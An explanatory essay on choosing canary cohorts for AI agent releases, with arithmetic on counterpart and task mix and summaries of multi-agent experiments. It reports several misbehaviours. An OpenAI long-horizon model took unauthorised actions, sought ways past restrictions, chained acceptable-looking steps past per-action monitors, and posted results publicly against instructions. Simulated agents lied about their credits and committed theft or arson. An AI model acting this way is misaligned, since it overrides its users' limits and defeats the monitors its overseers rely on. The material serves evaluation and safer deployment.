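# Counterpart and task mix in canary cohorts for AI agents

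## What a canary cohort is, and why it matters whom its agents meet

A canary cohort is the small group of users, customer organisations or regions that receives a new version of a piece of software first, while everyone else keeps the old one. If the new version does well there, the developer extends it step by step to the rest. If it does badly, the developer withdraws it, and only a few people have had the trouble of it. The name comes from coal mining: miners took caged canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame the men. Developers of AI agents now release new versions in the same way. (An agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks of several steps, with tools such as email, a database or a payment system. A new version may bring a new model, a new prompt or new permissions.)

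Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's *Site Reliability Workbook*, defines canarying as making a change in only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating the result. The part with the change is the canary, the rest is the control, and the team compares the two. If a new version fails on 20% of requests, releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits those failures to 1% of all requests. That 1% can be hard to notice among the other errors of a large system, so Google tells teams to measure the canary's error rate separately from the control's. Google automates much of this comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated service that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day by checking whether the canary was meaningfully worse than the control.

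### What makes a canary representative

A canary doesn't help much unless it resembles the full deployment that follows. Google lists four things for a team to get right. The first is size and duration. The canary must be large enough and run long enough to represent the whole deployment, and a handful of queries is not enough for a service whose queries vary a lot. The second is traffic volume. The canary must handle a representative sample of requests, which takes less traffic when the requests are more alike. The third is time of day, because performance faults typically show up only under heavy load, and a release at a quiet hour will miss them. The fourth is the choice of metrics. A team can measure the share of successful queries almost at once, but queue length may need more time or a bigger canary before it is informative.

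The list does not include who is at the other end of the interaction. That omission is reasonable for the chapter's example, a web application that returns things like the price of a product. Each request contains everything the server needs to answer it, so it doesn't matter whether the requester is patient, deceptive or automated.

Counterparts affect the results of an agent that negotiates, delegates or answers messages. The price at the end of a negotiation depends on what both sides did. An agent that delegates takes on its helper's mistakes and may pass along its own. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of one agent that makes up an inventory figure, which causes agents further down the supply chain to order too much or too little stock. An agent that answers messages works from text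 written by someone else, who may want it to do things its user would not like.

Google already asks for a representative sample of traffic, which would include messages from other agents, but a team cannot sample a conversation in advance the way it samples requests. What the other side writes in its third message depends on what the new version wrote in its second. Google's chapter describes a similar effect in its discussion of isolation. A client's first request may go to the canary, and the reply may change the client's second request, which then goes to the control. The chapter treats this as a problem for the comparison, but with agents, earlier replies shape later messages in every task.

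Davidovič and Beyer noted that a change to an application's front end can cause bad behaviour in the back end, so their service also compared the back ends that received traffic from the canary with those that did not. Google could do that because it ran both ends, but a developer whose agent negotiates with another firm's agent usually has records only from its own side.

### Counterparts, encounters and cells

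Suppose a bakery chain uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The chain is a tenant of the agent's developer, meaning a customer organisation with its own accounts, settings and data on a shared service. The user is the chain's accounts clerk. A counterpart is any agent or person, other than the user, that the agent deals with during a task, such as the flour mill's billing agent or the dairy's bookkeeper. An encounter is one task carried out with one counterpart, so a dispute over a late delivery that involves both the mill's agent and the haulier's agent counts as two encounters.

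Each encounter falls into a cell, which is one combination of counterpart type and task type, such as "another vendor's agent, disputed invoice" or "human bookkeeper, routine payment query". An agent's interaction environment is the distribution of counterparts and tasks it meets. The target mix is the share of encounters that the developer expects in each cell in the deployment the canary is supposed to predict.

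The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_c s_c \, r_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of encounters in cell $c$ and $r_c$ is the failure rate in that cell. This is the arithmetic of Google's 5% canary with 20% errors, carried over to kinds of encounter.

The same formula holds for the canary and for full deployment, with different numbers in it. Write $s_c$ and $r_c$ for the canary's shares and rates, and $t_c$ and $q_c$ for those of the deployment. The amount by which the canary understates the failure rate is

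$$\sum_c t_c q_c - \sum_c s_c r_c = \sum_c (t_c - s_c)\, r_c + \sum_c t_c\,(q_c - r_c)$$

So a canary can mislead in two ways. Its shares can differ from the target mix, which the sum with $(t_c - s_c)$ measures, or its failure rates within cells can differ from those in deployment, which the sum with $(q_c - r_c)$ measures.

No developer appears to have published a count of the counterparts that a real agent canary met, so these figures are invented too. Suppose there are only two cells, and the new version fails in 1% of encounters with agents of the same vendor and in 5% of encounters with any others. In the canary, 90% of encounters are with agents of the same vendor, so the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. In full deployment only 40% are, so the rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. The rate rises because a larger share of encounters is in the cell where the agent fails more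 often, even though its failure rate within each cell is unchanged.

A small canary cohort may miss a weakness entirely. Out of 500 encounters, about 50 would be with other vendors' agents, and if each of those had a 5% chance of failing, all 50 would go well about 8% of the time.

The control doesn't correct for this. Suppose the team draws its control from the same sort of tenants as the canary, so that both meet the same 90/10 mix, and the old version fails in 2% of encounters with agents of the same vendor and 3% of other encounters.

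| | Canary mix (90/10) | Deployment mix (40/60) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| New version | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The new version does clearly better than the old one in the canary but worse everywhere else. A less careful team that used the rest of the fleet as its control would compare 1.4% with 2.6% and see an even larger advantage for the new version.

Wrong rates within cells are harder to notice. Perhaps the few outside agents that the canary met came from big suppliers with good engineers, while those in the wider deployment are less reliable and the failure rate with them is 8%, not 5%. Full deployment then fails 5.2% of the time. The canary was off by 3.8 points, of which 2.0 come from the shares and 1.8 from the rates. Splitting the cell into large and small suppliers would turn some of the error in the rates into an error in the shares, which is easier to correct, but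 would leave fewer encounters in each cell. Rates may also change as the new version spreads, because one participant's result can depend on which version the others have (statisticians call this interference).

A change in shares alone can do a lot of damage, as it did in a case that involved different servers rather than different counterparts. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers suffered. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the same fault affected 16% of requests, a twentyfold increase. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed under 0.0004% on Google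 Cloud, so a team that judged the model by its Google Cloud customers would have found almost nothing wrong. Anthropic releases to small canary groups first, but it wrote that its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, in part because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### The same users can meet different counterparts

One remedy is to give the cohort the same proportions of trades, company sizes and countries as the customer base. This matches the user mix, the shares of different kinds of user in the cohort, but not necessarily the interaction environment.

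Suppose two groups of fifty bakery chains are alike in size, trade and number of invoices, and their clerks give their agents the same instructions. Most of the first group's mills and dairies bought billing agents from the vendor that supplies the bakeries' agent, while most of the second group's suppliers use something else. With the failure rates above and mixes of 90/10 and 40/60, the first group reports 1.4% failures and the second 3.4%. Customer characteristics would not distinguish the groups, because the difference is in their suppliers' agents, which the bakeries did not choose.

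Customers that look very different in a database may also have agents that meet similar counterparts. For example, a bakery's agents and a hospital kitchen's agents may meet mostly the same counterparts if the two buy from the same wholesalers.

Developers tend to pick cohorts for convenience, such as their own staff, customers who opt in, or one region. This choice also determines which counterparts the agents meet, though developers usually don't check who those are. Staff may not represent customers well even when no counterpart is involved. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that neither internal use nor its evaluations had at first reproduced the faults that users of its coding tool reported. An experiment that ran only inside the company had made one of those faults harder to reproduce.

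### What current guidance says about agent rollouts

Most published advice on releasing agents concerns how much traffic to expose to a new version. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new behavioural version at 5–10% of traffic, watching the quality metrics and promoting it only when those metrics show no problems. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting at 1–5%, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example. Other advice covers what to measure. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends thresholds for task completion, hallucination and tool choice, while *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) uses canaries to compare quality, latency and cost. A team could follow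 all of this advice without learning which counterparts its canary had met.

Some guidance covers what the new version should be exposed to. The January 2026 version of IMDA's framework suggests controlling a gradual rollout by users (trained or experienced ones first), by the tools and protocols open to the agent, and by the systems it can reach, with lower-risk internal systems first. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but the early agents may then deal mostly with colleagues and familiar systems, so the safest place to start is probably the least informative about how they deal with outsiders. IMDA revised the framework in May, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the revision adds material on multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

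Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a longer list of ways to bound a canary: the fraction of requests, users or tenants, classes of tools, number of tool calls, data domains, running time and resource budget. This list also omits counterparts. The paper is theoretical, with a simulation but no test on a real agent, and Lonkar acknowledges that its statistical guarantees do not prove that the tested distribution matches deployment.

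Research on canaries developed around software that teams judge by engagement or system metrics. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that few people have formally worked out what changes when the release is a model and its inputs are drifting.

If AWS's 5–10% is a random slice of all traffic, the canary will meet roughly the same mix of counterparts as the whole fleet does today, give or take chance. Developers should route at random where they can, but often they can't or shouldn't. Lonkar argues that a traffic split may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but that an agent which can change records or set off work in outside systems may belong in shadow mode or behind human approval rather than in live use. Staff trials and opt-in programmes are not random. Today's mix may also change. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*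 (2026) warns that new agents, tools and user habits keep appearing, so a version that passed earlier may not hold up on the current workload.

The mix of counterparts matters only if failure rates differ between them. If every cell has the same rate, any mix gives the same overall failure rate. A developer can check this before release by running the same tasks against different counterparts. IMDA already asks organisations to test agents together as well as individually.

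## Testing whether an agent's behaviour depends on its counterparts

Ordinary deployment records rarely show whether an agent's behaviour depends on its counterparts, because different counterparts bring different tasks. For example, a flour mill's agent sends flour invoices, while a dairy's agent argues about sour milk. A few experiments provide better evidence, and the one most like ordinary business is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for second-hand goods in the company's San Francisco office.

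### A market with agents on both sides

In December 2025, 69 employees each told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system, and nobody could intervene once trading started.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey.

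In the mixed markets, an Opus seller's possible buyers were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, which makes the results useful for testing the effect of counterparts. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 in deals with Haiku buyers and $18.63 in deals with Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55.

More than half of that gap may have nothing to do with how well the buyers bargained. When Anthropic estimated the effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, it came to only $2.45. The estimate comes from a regression on all 782 deals in the four markets, which has this form:

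$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{market} + b_S\,(\text{seller has Opus}) + b_B\,(\text{buyer has Opus}) + \text{noise}$$

Each item has its own constant, which accounts for differences in value between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, so only the 161 items that sold at least twice can help show how the models differ. On average, an Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45.

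The raw averages have no such correction for the goods bought. Suppose that Opus buyers pay $10 for a lamp and $50 for a bicycle, and that Haiku buyers pay $2 more for either. If lamps make up 80% of Opus buyers' purchases and 70% of Haiku buyers', with bicycles making up the rest, the average prices are $18 and $24. The raw gap of $6 includes $4 that comes from the difference in task mix rather than from the counterpart.

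This could happen even in a randomised experiment because chance assigned models to people, but the agents then chose their own deals. There were only a few dozen people on each side, and the median price was $12 while the mean was $20.05, so a few expensive items could change an average a lot.

The goods may not explain all of the remaining $3.10. The regression assumes that having Haiku costs a buyer the same amount whoever the seller is. If Opus sellers were especially good at exploiting Haiku buyers, some of the $3.10 would be a real effect of that pairing, which the regression misses because it averages across sellers. The $2.45 is also uncertain, because its p-value of 0.015 implies a 95% interval of roughly $0.50 to $4.40.

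Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with self-selected participants, and it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It also warns that completed deals are not a random sample of possible deals, so the regression might overstate what Opus agents gained by bargaining if they were better at finding good opportunities. Both models came from one vendor, so the experiment does not show how either would do against another company's agent.

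Still, I wouldn't want to run a canary assuming there are no effects like this. They are large next to a median price of $12, and the participants didn't notice them, so a team that judged its canary by user satisfaction would have missed them. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

People's instructions to their agents mattered much less than the model. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively paid no less than other buyers. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference is explained by their starting prices, which were about $26 higher. A team that has to sort counterparts into types therefore has a reason to start with the counterpart's model, if it can identify it.

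### Agents in mixed company

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences, on weaker evidence, from a simulated town. Five copies of the town ran for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on new rules, and were told not to steal, attack each other or burn down buildings. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table gives violent acts, thefts and arson as a share of all actions.

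| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The fall in Grok's rate may overstate the effect of counterparts, because the two rates cover different periods. Every agent in the all-Grok town was dead within four days, while the mixed town ran for all 15. Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, so the rate for its first four days would probably be higher than the rate for the whole run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained the Grok agents, but a fairer comparison would use the same days in both towns.

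The other changes are based on very few agents. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, with violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Those differences between copies of the same model are far bigger than the fall from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rise from zero consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three.

The figures come from one representative run per town. Repeated runs took a similar course but gave different numbers, and Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models. They work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that long runs with many agents reveal what ordinary tests miss. The experiment is a good reason to test for counterpart effects, but it doesn't reliably show how large they are.

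The answer can also depend on which outcome a team looks at. The all-Claude town had no violations of the kinds in the table, yet it had the most confirmed lies, at 18. In almost all of them, an agent claimed to have run out of credits when it had not. None of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. Two Claude agents are too few to conclude much from, but Claude looked slightly worse on violations in the mixed town and better on lies.

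### Separating the peers from the rules

In a town like this, peers, resources and local laws all change together, so a simpler game allows a closer look at each. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues put agents in groups of five and gave each agent 20 tokens a round (*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, 2026). An agent could keep its tokens or put some into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group. Each token in the pool returns 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. Some groups also had a manager who could punish and reward the others.

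Alibaba's model Qwen Plus changed its behaviour the most. It never contributed in groups made up only of Qwen Plus agents, without messages or a manager, but it contributed in every round when grouped with four other models, with messages and an elected manager. However, this comparison changes the group's members, the messages and the manager all at once. The other experiments show how much the first two matter.

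| Qwen's group | Messages | Manager | Rounds in which Qwen contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own kind | No | No | 0% |
| Own kind | Yes | No | 62% |
| Own kind | Yes | Yes | 56–76% |
| Four other models | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Four Claude agents | Yes | No | At least 97.5% |

Messages alone raised Qwen's contribution rate from 0% to 62%. The cleanest estimate of the effect of peers is therefore the rise from 62% to at least 97.5%, because both groups had messages and neither had a manager. (The 97.5% comes from the group's overall rate of 99.5%. Even if every missed contribution was Qwen's, it missed only one round in 40.) This effect is large, but it is about a third of the full jump from 0% to 100%.

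Seyedin and colleagues conclude that, without a manager, peers can keep one defector contributing but not two. Their results support a narrower claim, because four Claude agents kept Qwen contributing but four generally cooperative agents of different kinds may not have. That mixed group combined Qwen, the only habitual defector, with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, and its overall rate was only 85.5% without a manager.

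They also swapped managers while keeping the workers the same, which is very close to the test a developer needs. Claude workers gave an average of 19.88 tokens a round under Grok but only 10.00 under Qwen. The headline measure didn't show this difference because it counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, and the workers contributed something in 100% of rounds under both managers.

Seyedin and colleagues ran only two trials each for the unmanaged mixed groups and the manager swaps, and they give no estimates of variance. Chance seems to affect the results a good deal. Gemini groups without messages or a manager contributed in 96% of rounds in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same listed settings. Qwen groups with an elected manager reached 88.5% or more, well above the range in the table, in an experiment whose prompts also described the opponents. A developer who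 ran each condition only a few times could easily mistake variation of this size for an effect of counterparts.

### What the agent believes about the other side

A counterpart can affect an agent through what it does or through what the agent takes it to be. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, isolated the second effect. They gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions from nine sets of tasks, and for each model kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. They then showed the model each of these questions again, with the same wrong answer from all seven supposed peers. They varied only the peers' labels and a sentence that told the model which group it belonged to.

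Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. They switched 16.7% of the time when labels put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% of the time when labels put the peers in another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with models assigned to Group Blue following Group Green only 4.2% of the time. Human peers were an exception, since the models followed them 11.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate without labels.

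These effects mostly faded when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering. The rate without labels fell to 6.7%. The rates with labels were 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. So the result of a counterpart test applies to the configuration tested, and a developer that later cuts an agent's reasoning budget should run the test again.

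In the hierarchical game, by contrast, five of the six models changed their cooperation by less than five percentage points when Seyedin and colleagues told agents that their opponents were human or AI. Naming the opponents' models made no difference either. One possible reason is that those agents could see the results of each other's choices for 20 rounds, while the models in the conformity study saw a single letter from each peer. A label probably matters most when the agent has little other information about its counterpart, as in a first message from an unknown supplier.

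An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it expects to happen later. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on questions with no right answer, such as whether to display an apple or a banana. Four of the models conformed to their peers more often when the vote was public, and five did when the prompt also said that the vote would affect later evaluations. Most also conformed more when they expected to keep working with the same group. An agent may therefore treat a supplier it deals with every week differently from a new one that runs the same model and sends the same invoice.

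### People as counterparts

There is less evidence on human counterparts. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for staff at the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. In a second phase, newer models ran the shop with better software and more machines, including some in New York and London. The shop became profitable, though The Decoder reported that people could still manipulate it. The agent also served the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters trying to break it got it to give away a PlayStation 5.

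Project Vend is good evidence that people can push an agent into bad deals, but it doesn't show whether reporters do so more than staff. The models, software and locations changed along with the customers, and Anthropic notes that even its own two phases weren't completely separate. The staff weren't gentle customers either. Comparing the two groups would require running the same version of the shop for both, with the same stock and prices.

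Testing with people is slow and expensive, so a team may want to use language models to play their part, but the simulated people may be too alike. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine models replay an experiment in which hundreds of people had repeatedly chosen whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. Even the model that came closest to the human average produced players who varied too little. On one network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the simulated players. A panel of simulated bookkeepers would probably contain too few of the very stubborn ones, who may cause most of the failures.

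### A crossed test for one's own agent

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a crossed test, in which every version of the agent does every task with every type of counterpart. The following example uses the bakery's invoice agent and invented numbers.

The team first rebuilds a few hundred past disputes as test cases, each with an invoice, a delivery record and the correct settlement. It then assembles a panel of counterparts: its own billing agent, agents from several other vendors, and some paid bookkeepers. The old and new versions of the invoice agent each handle every case with every agent on the panel. Bookkeepers would remember a case, so none of them sees the same one twice, and the team rotates the cases among them so that none gets all the easy ones.

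All counterparts should get the same private instructions, including the lowest settlement they may accept. Otherwise the team may repeat the problem with the aggressive sellers in Project Deal, whose higher prices came mostly from higher asking prices. The counterparts must also reply live, since recorded messages don't change with what the new version writes.

The team should clear the agents' memories between cases, unless it also wants to test repeated dealings. It should name the counterpart's vendor in some cases and not in others, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the counterpart's behaviour. It should also choose its outcomes before it starts. A dispute that never reaches a settlement has to count as a result, because dropping it would bring back the problem of counting only completed deals. It also helps to record amounts, such as the money lost on each invoice,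 alongside a pass or fail, because a yes-or-no measure can hide a lot, as the Claude workers' contributions show.

The results go into a table by pair. These are the failure rates from the earlier bakery example:

| | Same vendor's agent | Other vendors' agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| New version | 1% | 5% | +4 points |
| New minus old | −1 point | +2 points | +3 points |

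The right-hand column shows how much each version's failure rate depends on its counterpart. The bottom right figure, called the interaction, is what matters for choosing between versions. If both versions failed 2 points more often with other vendors' agents, the interaction would be zero. A canary with too few such agents would then understate both failure rates but still measure the difference between the versions correctly. Here the interaction is 3 points, and which version is better depends on the counterpart.

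To judge how far chance could explain a difference, the team compares results case by case. For case $i$, let $d_i$ be the result with another vendor's agent minus the result with the same vendor's agent. The estimated effect is the average of the $d_i$, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and $n$ is the number of cases. Ten runs of one dispute still count as one case. They reduce the noise in that dispute but add no information about other disputes. The team should also run one pairing twice with nothing changed, as a check on how much results vary by themselves.

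If "other vendors' agents" means three particular agents, the team has a sample of three counterparts, no matter how many cases those agents handle. It should report the results for each agent separately before averaging them. If the agent being tested works in groups, the team should also test it in groups, because results from pairs would not have predicted that Qwen behaves differently with four Claude agents than with a mixture of other models.

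### When a team can ignore counterparts

The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough to show that an agent behaves the same way with different counterparts. In the conformity study, models followed peers from their own model family 16.4% of the time, against 13.3% without labels, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). This was due to one small model that behaved unusually. Without it, the increase was 4.4 points and clearly significant.

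The team needs evidence that any difference is too small to matter, so it has to decide beforehand how small that is. This depends on how far the canary's mix could be from the target mix. If failure rates within cells stay the same, then

$$\left|\sum_c (t_c - s_c)\, r_c\right| \le D \times (r_{\max} - r_{\min}), \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |t_c - s_c|$$

Here $D$ is the share of encounters that would have to move to another cell to turn one mix into the other. In the bakery example $D$ is 0.5 and the new version's rates differ by 4 points, so the error can be at most 2 points, which is what it was. A team that can tolerate an error of half a point and is confident that $D$ is no more than 0.5 can accept failure rates that differ by up to 1 point. If it knows nothing about the mix, it should assume that $D$ is 1, and can accept a difference of only half a point.

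The team can ignore counterparts if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. This is called an equivalence test, and it usually uses a 90% interval. If the team wants to compare versions, the interaction has to pass the same test. The difference also has to pass within each important type of task, because averaging disputed invoices with routine ones can hide a difference on the disputed ones.

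This takes many encounters when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% with both types of counterpart, the margin is 1 percentage point, and all encounters are independent. The team would need about 1,060 encounters with each type for the interval to fit within the margin, even if the two observed rates were identical. It would need about 3,400 with each type for an 80% chance of passing, and roughly twice that for the interaction. Comparing the same cases across counterparts or measuring the outcome in money can reduce these numbers.

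Many teams will end up with an interval that includes zero but also extends past the margin. They can't conclude either that counterparts matter or that they can be ignored. The practical course is to assume that counterparts matter and record which ones the canary's agents meet, which is usually cheaper than several thousand more test runs.

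## How internal, opt-in and regional cohorts change counterparts and tasks

A team that records which counterparts its canary meets can get a fair idea of where to look for skew from how it picked the cohort, because staff, volunteers and single regions each shift the mix of counterparts in a fairly predictable direction. Companies have released a good deal of information about who uses their agents and for what, but very little about the agents and people those agents deal with. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools for agents, notes that there is little evidence even on which environments agents work in, and that existing studies concentrate on platforms based in the United States. Anything the usage figures suggest about counterparts is therefore inference.

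### Staff

If a developer gives a new version to its own staff first, it hears about faults quickly and can withdraw the version without upsetting customers. Because the staff all use the same product, their agents probably deal with other agents from the same vendor more often than a customer's agents would.

The best figures come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with people who have business accounts at other organisations and people who have personal accounts. Nearly all active OpenAI staff use Codex each week. At other organisations, only 17.3% of the people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks had used Codex. So if an agent at OpenAI deals with a randomly chosen colleague of its user, that colleague almost certainly has a Codex agent too, while at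 another organisation the chance is about one in six. These estimates are rough, because Codex users at other organisations probably work near each other, and a colleague who has an agent may still answer in person.

Staff also use the product differently, as these figures for one week in June 2026 show. (A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task, sometimes with software attached.)

| | OpenAI staff | Other organisations | Individuals |
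|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Used at least one skill | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

More than a quarter of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Each agent has its own thread and a largely separate workspace, so these agents are not necessarily each other's counterparts. But two agents that edit the same code have to handle each other's changes, so I expect a staff canary to contain more interactions between copies of the same model.

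The people in a staff cohort are also unusual. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check. One security engineer described a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude and said that only someone with experience would notice the danger. Users like these catch many mistakes before they reach a counterpart, so a staff canary may record few bad outcomes even when the agent makes many errors.

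Colleagues on the receiving end probably help in the same way. Someone who knows the agent can guess what a garbled message meant and reply with the missing detail. But colleagues can also take advantage of it, as Anthropic's staff did when they talked the shop agent in Project Vend into selling at a loss. The traders in Project Deal were also Anthropic employees. Employees differ from outside counterparts more in motive. An employee who tricks an agent may be curious about what it will do, while a supplier who does so wants the money and will try again.

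Whether a staff cohort contains too much software work depends on the product. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex users at other organisations concentrated more on coding than OpenAI's staff did, while staff did more research, business administration and engineering operations. A staff canary of a coding agent might therefore contain too little ordinary coding. The same staff would give the bakery's invoice agent far too much software work and hardly any bakery work. Anthropic's survey can't show whether staff cohorts contain too much software work, because it covered only technical staff, of whom 55% used Claude every day for debugging and 42% for understanding code.

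Staff agents also work mostly with internal tools, whose owners want the agent to succeed. Agents that browse the web use sites owned by third parties, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that these owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to agree terms with it. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. The owner of an internal wiki is unlikely to make such a threat. OpenAI also sets no limit on how much its staff use AI, so their agents never have to abandon a long exchange for lack of budget.

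A staff canary might be a better guide to the tasks outside users will set next year than to those they will set next month. According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI's use of Codex in the second half of 2025 resembled that of outside organisations in mid-2026. Outside users are also moving towards harder work. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours of an experienced person's time rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The argument does not extend to counterparts, because a bakery that learns to use agents like an AI company will still deal with a bakery's suppliers.

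### What OpenAI learned from limited internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that internal use can reveal behaviour that evaluations miss. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes took actions that nobody had authorised, and it kept looking for ways past restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually and added up to something its users would have refused.

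OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

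Failures are much easier to stop and investigate when the users are employees rather than customers. A company can tell its employees to stop using a model that afternoon, but a customer halfway through its month-end accounts would need warning and a replacement. Employees can also explain what they asked for and show the developers the whole session. Johnston and colleagues studied Codex use through automated classifiers so that no researcher read the users' messages, which protects privacy but is a poor way to investigate a strange failure. And when an agent damages something, it is usually better for the damage to fall on the company that built it than on a customer's supplier. I think these reasons justify starting with employees in most cases, even though they are the least typical users. The main exception is an agent with wide permissions on sensitive internal systems, which could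 do more harm inside the company than in a customer's restricted account.

However, OpenAI's staff used the model for their own work. The published examples involve machine-learning contests, difficult technical problems and the company's own computing systems, and the same model had earlier disproved a conjecture in geometry. None of this resembles dealing with an outside business, such as disputing a late delivery with a dairy. The replays also used internal situations, so the new safeguards passed a test on the same narrow range of work. OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the distribution of real use, and this model had so far been used only internally. Internal use can still reveal failures that are worth fixing for any customer, but finding none is only weak evidence about how agents will behave with strangers.

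The effects also reached outside the company. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better method and posted it on the contest's public page, although it had been told to share results only on an internal channel. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

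So another company's model changed its behavior because of a test it had no part in. The result was harmless, and arguably useful, but a false claim about a supplier could spread in the same way. Withdrawing the new version would not remove what others had already copied, so rollback is easy only while the agent's work stays inside the company. Copying can also distort the comparison with the control group, because control agents that copy the canary's public work improve too, making the new version's advantage look smaller than it is.

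### Customers who opt in

Volunteers expect early versions to have faults, and many enjoy reporting them. Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, the documentation of a platform for running many agents together, suggests releasing a new agent to a small group of beta users because they may reveal gaps that developers missed. But people who ask for early access to a new agent tend to use agents more than others do, and often for different tasks.

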